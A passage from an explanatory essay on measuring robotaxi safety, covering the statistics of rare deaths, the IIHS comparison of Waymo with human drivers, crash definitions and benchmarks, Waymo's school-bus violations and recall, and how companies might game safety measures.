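The automated vehicle is 27 per cent safer overall but twice as dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists, who gain nothing from the passengers' extra safety. The added risk could also fall on a smaller group, such as wheelchair users or children, if the perception software was trained on few examples of them, and the overall figure would hardly change.

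Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen proposed in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023) that the law should hold an automated driver to the same duty of care as a human one. Under their proposal, if a person would be negligent for running a red light and hitting someone, the manufacturer would be liable when its vehicle does the same. The fleet's average safety record would not excuse the manufacturer, just as a good record over millions of miles doesn't excuse a human driver.

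Supporters of early release can reply that human driving already spreads risk unfairly, and that refusing to release a vehicle that saves lives overall leads to more deaths. In the table, refusing would mean accepting 0.3 more deaths per 100 million miles to protect pedestrians and cyclists from an increase of 0.2. They can also point out that liability applies mainly after a crash, so it can't settle whether to release the vehicle. Koopman's position is strongest where the developer could avoid the harm by slowing the cars near pedestrians, while keeping most of the gain for passengers.

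European law addresses part of the objection. An automated vehicle must not treat the lives of people outside it as less important than those of its occupants, and when a risk to life is unavoidable, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. These rules govern how the vehicle behaves in an emergency, but the definition of unreasonable risk still refers to the overall level of risk for occupants and other road users together. A vehicle like the one in the table could therefore count as free of unreasonable risk.

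A regulator could close the gap by requiring the vehicle to be at least as safe as human driving for each major group. In the terms used earlier for trajectories, the vehicle would have to dominate human driving, not just beat it on a weighted total. Deciding which groups count is difficult. Separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in other cars would catch the largest shifts in risk. A limit for every group that could be harmed would be fairer, but the smallest groups have so few crashes that a company might never be able to show it had met their limits. For those groups, a regulator could instead require direct tests, for example of whether the car detects and stops for a wheelchair user as reliably as for anyone else.

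## Showing that a vehicle meets the standard

A limit of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, the American average in 2024, is useful as a release standard only if someone can tell whether a vehicle meets it. That is hard because deaths are so rare. A dangerous vehicle can travel many miles without killing anyone, and a safe one can be in a fatal crash in its first week.

### Miles without a death

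Suppose deaths happen at random, at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−λn). For 95 per cent confidence, the distance must be long enough that a vehicle exactly at the limit would complete it without a death only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / λ

The top of the fraction is about 3.00 and λ is 1.19 per 100 million, so n is about 252 million miles.

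The method comes from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016). They used a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which gave 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

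That total is just enough if nobody died. Waymo doesn't list deaths separately, and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical test of them. Each death raises the distance needed to show a rate below 1.19 with the same confidence:

| Deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 252 million |
| 1 | 399 million |
| 2 | 529 million |
| 3 | 652 million |

Many good vehicles would also fail the test. A vehicle with a quarter of the human death rate has only a 47 per cent chance of driving 252 million miles without a death. One that is 10 per cent safer than human drivers has a 7 per cent chance, hardly better than the 5 per cent for a vehicle that is just as safe as human drivers.

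This is a problem for the early release that Kalra and Groves recommended, at 10 per cent safer than the average driver. Kalra and Paddock also describe a test for vehicles that do have fatal crashes, which checks whether the upper end of the estimated death rate is below the human rate. To have an even chance of passing, a vehicle needs roughly

n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

miles, where H is the human rate and λ is the vehicle's true rate. For a vehicle that is 10 per cent safer, this comes to about 20 billion miles, or 75 times Waymo's total. A regulator could set the threshold at 10 per cent, but no company could use deaths to show that its vehicle had met it.

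Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. Waymo's mileage is consistent with this conclusion, because the company drove most of those miles after opening its service to the public.

### What 50 million miles can support

Ordinary crashes happen often enough that researchers can get an answer much sooner. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile.

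The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counted 64 crashes over just under 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

With 64 crashes, chance could move the rate considerably. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles, and even the top of that range is 60 per cent below the human rate. The interval ignores uncertainty in the human rate, but the random part of that uncertainty is very small because the rate is based on about 900,000 crashes.

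The same miles provide almost no evidence about the risk of death. At the national rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is about 0.6. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have had a 55 per cent chance of the same result.

The evidence also gets thinner when it is split by city:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Human crashes per million miles |
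|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 0.75–1.56 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 1.01–2.30 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 0.43–2.53 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 0.44–13.0 | 3.48 |

Waymo did better than human drivers in Phoenix and Los Angeles, and probably in San Francisco. Two crashes in Austin can't settle anything.

Splitting the data by type of crash has the same effect. Waymo's cars were in three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69 times. The cars could therefore have been much safer or much more dangerous around cyclists than human drivers are.

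### What counts as a crash

Companies had to tell NHTSA about any contact that caused damage, however slight, until the agency raised the threshold in June 2025. By contrast, Waymo cites estimates that people don't report 60 per cent of damage-only crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police.

To deal with this, Teoh and colleagues read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the incidents where this didn't happen. They counted "maybe" cases as reportable to avoid making the automated cars look safer than they were.

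The result depends heavily on that judgement:

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row isn't a fair comparison, because it counts every scrape involving a Waymo car but only the human crashes reported to police. But it shows how a critic and a company could both quote real numbers and reach opposite conclusions.

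A similar mistake is to compare a rate of crashed vehicles with a rate of crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles. According to Waymo, the American rate in 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. A robotaxi that crashed exactly as often as the average human-driven vehicle would look more than 70 per cent worse if it were compared with the 1.9 figure.

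### Which human drivers to compare with

The benchmark should come from similar roads. Teoh and colleagues left out motorways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them during the study. Even so, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit for both groups, so the researchers couldn't work out how much of Waymo's advantage came from driving on slower roads.

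The choice of area can greatly affect the human crash rate used as a benchmark. For San Francisco, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71, more than five times as high. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injuries, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5. It also gives more weight to the busy parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS figure covers a wider region that includes Oakland. Waymo's latest injury rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90 per cent below its own benchmark but only 47 per cent below the IIHS one. The second comparison is rough because the years and definitions differ. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also explain why the IIHS study found a smaller gap in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

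Waymo's adjustment for location is reasonable, since a car that drives in a crowded city centre should be compared with people who drive there. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. It says the public mileage data aren't detailed enough to do so.

Both comparisons use the average for all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below this average doesn't in itself make a vehicle safe. Waymo has also compared its cars with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how far people drive in that state.

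The IIHS result suggests that Waymo could also meet a somewhat stricter benchmark. Careful drivers would need to crash about 60 per cent less often than average to match the top of Waymo's interval. The earlier estimate of sober drivers' death rate was about 30 per cent below average, although the figure for ordinary crashes may be different.

Whether a vehicle passes can also depend on how severe a crash must be to count. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, people wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. According to the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars are 3.2 times as safe if every reportable crash counts, and 5.3 times as safe if only injury crashes do.

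Part of the difference is that a robotaxi often has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the study's crashes, 31 were empty. Crashes caused only property damage for 81 per cent of the empty cars, compared with 55 per cent of the occupied ones. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags go off even in an empty car. Its reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as its reduction in injuries, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the gap.

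### The latest figures, and the missing ones

Waymo's data up to the end of June 2026 cover more than five times as many miles as the IIHS study:

| Outcome | Waymo per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate number of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 |

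The company did this analysis itself, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat it. The overall reduction in injuries it found is also close to the 81 per cent that Teoh and colleagues found by another method. The newer data also answer the question about cyclists. Waymo's cars had 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with the 65 its benchmark predicts.

The first row includes fatal crashes and contains only about three crashes in total, so at most about three crashes were fatal, unless Waymo couldn't get the police report for others. That is encouraging, but at the national rate about three people would have died over the same distance.

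No such comparison is possible for other companies, which have to report their crashes but not their mileage. Most publish little or no mileage data. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, including crashes with a supervisor on board. Ten crashes would be an excellent record over 20 million miles but a terrible one over 1 million. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports. A good result for Waymo is not evidence that other robotaxis are safe.

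### Passing school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. According to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, in one of these a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

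The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day, but Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed an update on 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In December it filed the recall described earlier, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

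The violations continued, and the Austin count had reached 23 by January, according to Education Week (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out.

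In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The agency has not published the total number of incidents or reached a conclusion. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is a good sign, but a car is cited only if a camera or an officer catches it, and schools close for the summer.

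None of this shows up in the crash statistics. In Austin, Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 84 per cent below its human benchmark. Passing a bus without hitting anyone does not raise that rate, even if a child was a few steps away.

Injuries from such a fault could also be too rare to noticeably change the average. Suppose a fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes one in twenty, and injures a child in one of every 1,000 violations. It would illegally pass 500 buses every 100 million miles and injure a child about once every 200 million miles. Its injury crashes per 100 million miles would rise from 67 to 67.5, compared with 377 for human drivers, so the overall reduction would still be 82 per cent.

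Human drivers also break this rule. Five of them passed the same bus on 12 January, four before the Waymo car and one after it. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, argues that the important questions are how often robotaxis break the rule compared with people, and how quickly companies fix the fault. Comparing the two requires the number of stopped buses each group encounters, as well as the number it passes. The number of encounters is missing, and Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers depends on it. Twenty-three violations in 500 encounters would be a failure rate of 4.6 per cent, while 23 in 50,000 would be 0.05 per cent.

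A regulator could set a separate limit for this rule and test compliance with the same formula as for deaths. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. If there were one violation, it would need about 4,700 encounters in total. A fleet would have to meet this limit as well as the one on its overall crash rate.

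### After a software update

Past miles show how safely the software in use at the time drove. Waymo calculates one crash rate across all its software releases, partly because splitting the data by release would make each result less certain. Researchers also combine data when they study emergency braking systems from several manufacturers.

But an update can introduce a fault. The school bus recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Those dates suggest that the August update caused or worsened the problem. Tens of millions of miles driven with earlier software could not have revealed a fault that a later update introduced.

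A combined rate can also hide a bad release. Suppose a fleet has driven 270 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million, and a new version is twice as dangerous. After 10 million miles, the new version will have had about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, but the combined rate will have risen only from 0.67 to 0.69. The 13 crashes would be a clear warning if counted separately, because a version as safe as the old one would have at least that many only about 2 per cent of the time.

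Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they could produce this warning within weeks. Deaths are too rare to provide it that quickly. At the human rate, 0.12 deaths would be expected over 10 million miles, so a version five times as deadly as human drivers would probably cover that distance without killing anyone.

Restarting the count after every small change would be too strict, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. A company could instead keep the old evidence for the parts it hasn't changed and retest the rest. It would then have to show that the change had no effect elsewhere, which is difficult with a machine-learned driving system because retraining can alter its behaviour in any situation.

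### Tests that need fewer miles

Kalra and Paddock wanted developers to find other ways of showing that a vehicle is safe. According to GlobalSpec, the RAND report suggested some, including simulators, accelerated testing and scenario tests.

A scenario test puts the car straight into a difficult situation. If it meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, 3,000 encounters would take about 30 million miles of ordinary driving. A simulator could run them in a day. To turn the results into a crash rate, the company multiplies how often each situation occurs by how often the car fails in it, then adds up the answers:

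crashes per mile = sum of (encounters per mile × chance of a crash per encounter)

Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously in front of an automated car once every 1,000 miles, and the car crashes in one of every 100,000 such encounters. That adds one crash per 100 million miles. If a child runs out from behind a parked car once every 20,000 miles, and the automated car hits one child in every 1,000, that adds five crashes over the same distance. A company that tested only cut-ins would miss five-sixths of these crashes, and its estimate would also leave out crashes in any situation that nobody thought of.

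Waymo used simulation to replay fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which road mileage can't yet provide. But all these crashes began with human drivers, so the replays can't reveal crashes that only an automated car would cause. A simulation also has to include everything that affects the decision. A test of the driving software alone would have missed the mistake on 12 January, which the remote worker made after the car had stopped for the bus and sent a sensible query.

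Counting near misses is another short cut, because they are much more common than crashes. The 95 per cent margin of error in a rate, as a share of the rate, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of events. The margin is 62 per cent with 10 crashes and 6 per cent with 1,000 near misses.

Comparing near misses can mislead if the ratio of near misses to crashes differs between human drivers and automated cars. Suppose human drivers have 100 near misses for every crash, and an automated car has 1,000 because it reacts faster. If both have the same number of near misses, the automated car crashes a tenth as often, and the comparison would hide its advantage. The comparison could also make an automated car look safer than it is. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian won't brake or swerve, so a measure based on hard braking would record nothing unless the car hit them. Near misses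 are therefore most useful for comparing two versions of the same system, where the ratio is less likely to have changed.

### When developers aim at the measure

A measure that works well as a check can stop working once a company tries to score well on it, even if the company acts honestly. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart.

One way is through repeated testing. Suppose a company develops 20 versions of its software, all exactly as dangerous as human drivers, and gives each one a test that such a version passes only 5 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one passes is

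1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent

If the company releases the first version that passes, it will probably release one that passed by luck. This is a particular danger of satisficing at release, but choosing the highest-scoring of the 20 versions would not help, because their scores differ only by luck. The remedy is to test the chosen version again on new scenarios and to count the failed attempts when judging the successful one.

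A company can also lower its crash rate by adding easy miles. Suppose its cars drive 10 million miles in a busy city centre, with 2 crashes per million miles, then add 10 million on quiet streets, where the rate is 0.2. The overall rate falls from 2 to 1.1, although nobody in the city centre is safer. Waymo's adjustment for location would correct for this, because the human benchmark would fall too, but it would not correct for a shift from late nights to quiet mornings on the same streets.

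A company could also influence the result through its crash reports. Companies write the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues had to judge, and nearly all the descriptions had parts blacked out. Phrases such as "minor damage" are ambiguous, and 39 of the 64 Waymo crashes were in the "maybe" category. There is no sign that Waymo worded its reports to influence the result, but a company whose permit depended on the count would have a reason to. Teoh and colleagues recommend standard codes for damage and a ban on blacking out whole descriptions.

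The most serious problem with crashes per mile is that it leaves out other kinds of harm. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station hasn't crashed, and neither had most of the cars that stalled in San Francisco's power cut. If regulators judged companies only by crashes per mile, a company could easily improve its results by making its cars stop whenever the software's confidence was low. Regulators would also need to count blocked emergency vehicles, traffic violations and time spent stationary in live lanes.

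Using more measures makes it harder to improve one at the expense of the rest, but a company can still learn to satisfy a fixed list. Regulators can keep some test scenarios secret and replace them regularly, since developers learn something about the test from each result. Waymo publishes its benchmarks and methods before it has driven enough miles to use them, which is also good practice. It has already done this for fatal crashes, which will make it harder to choose a more flattering comparison after seeing the results.
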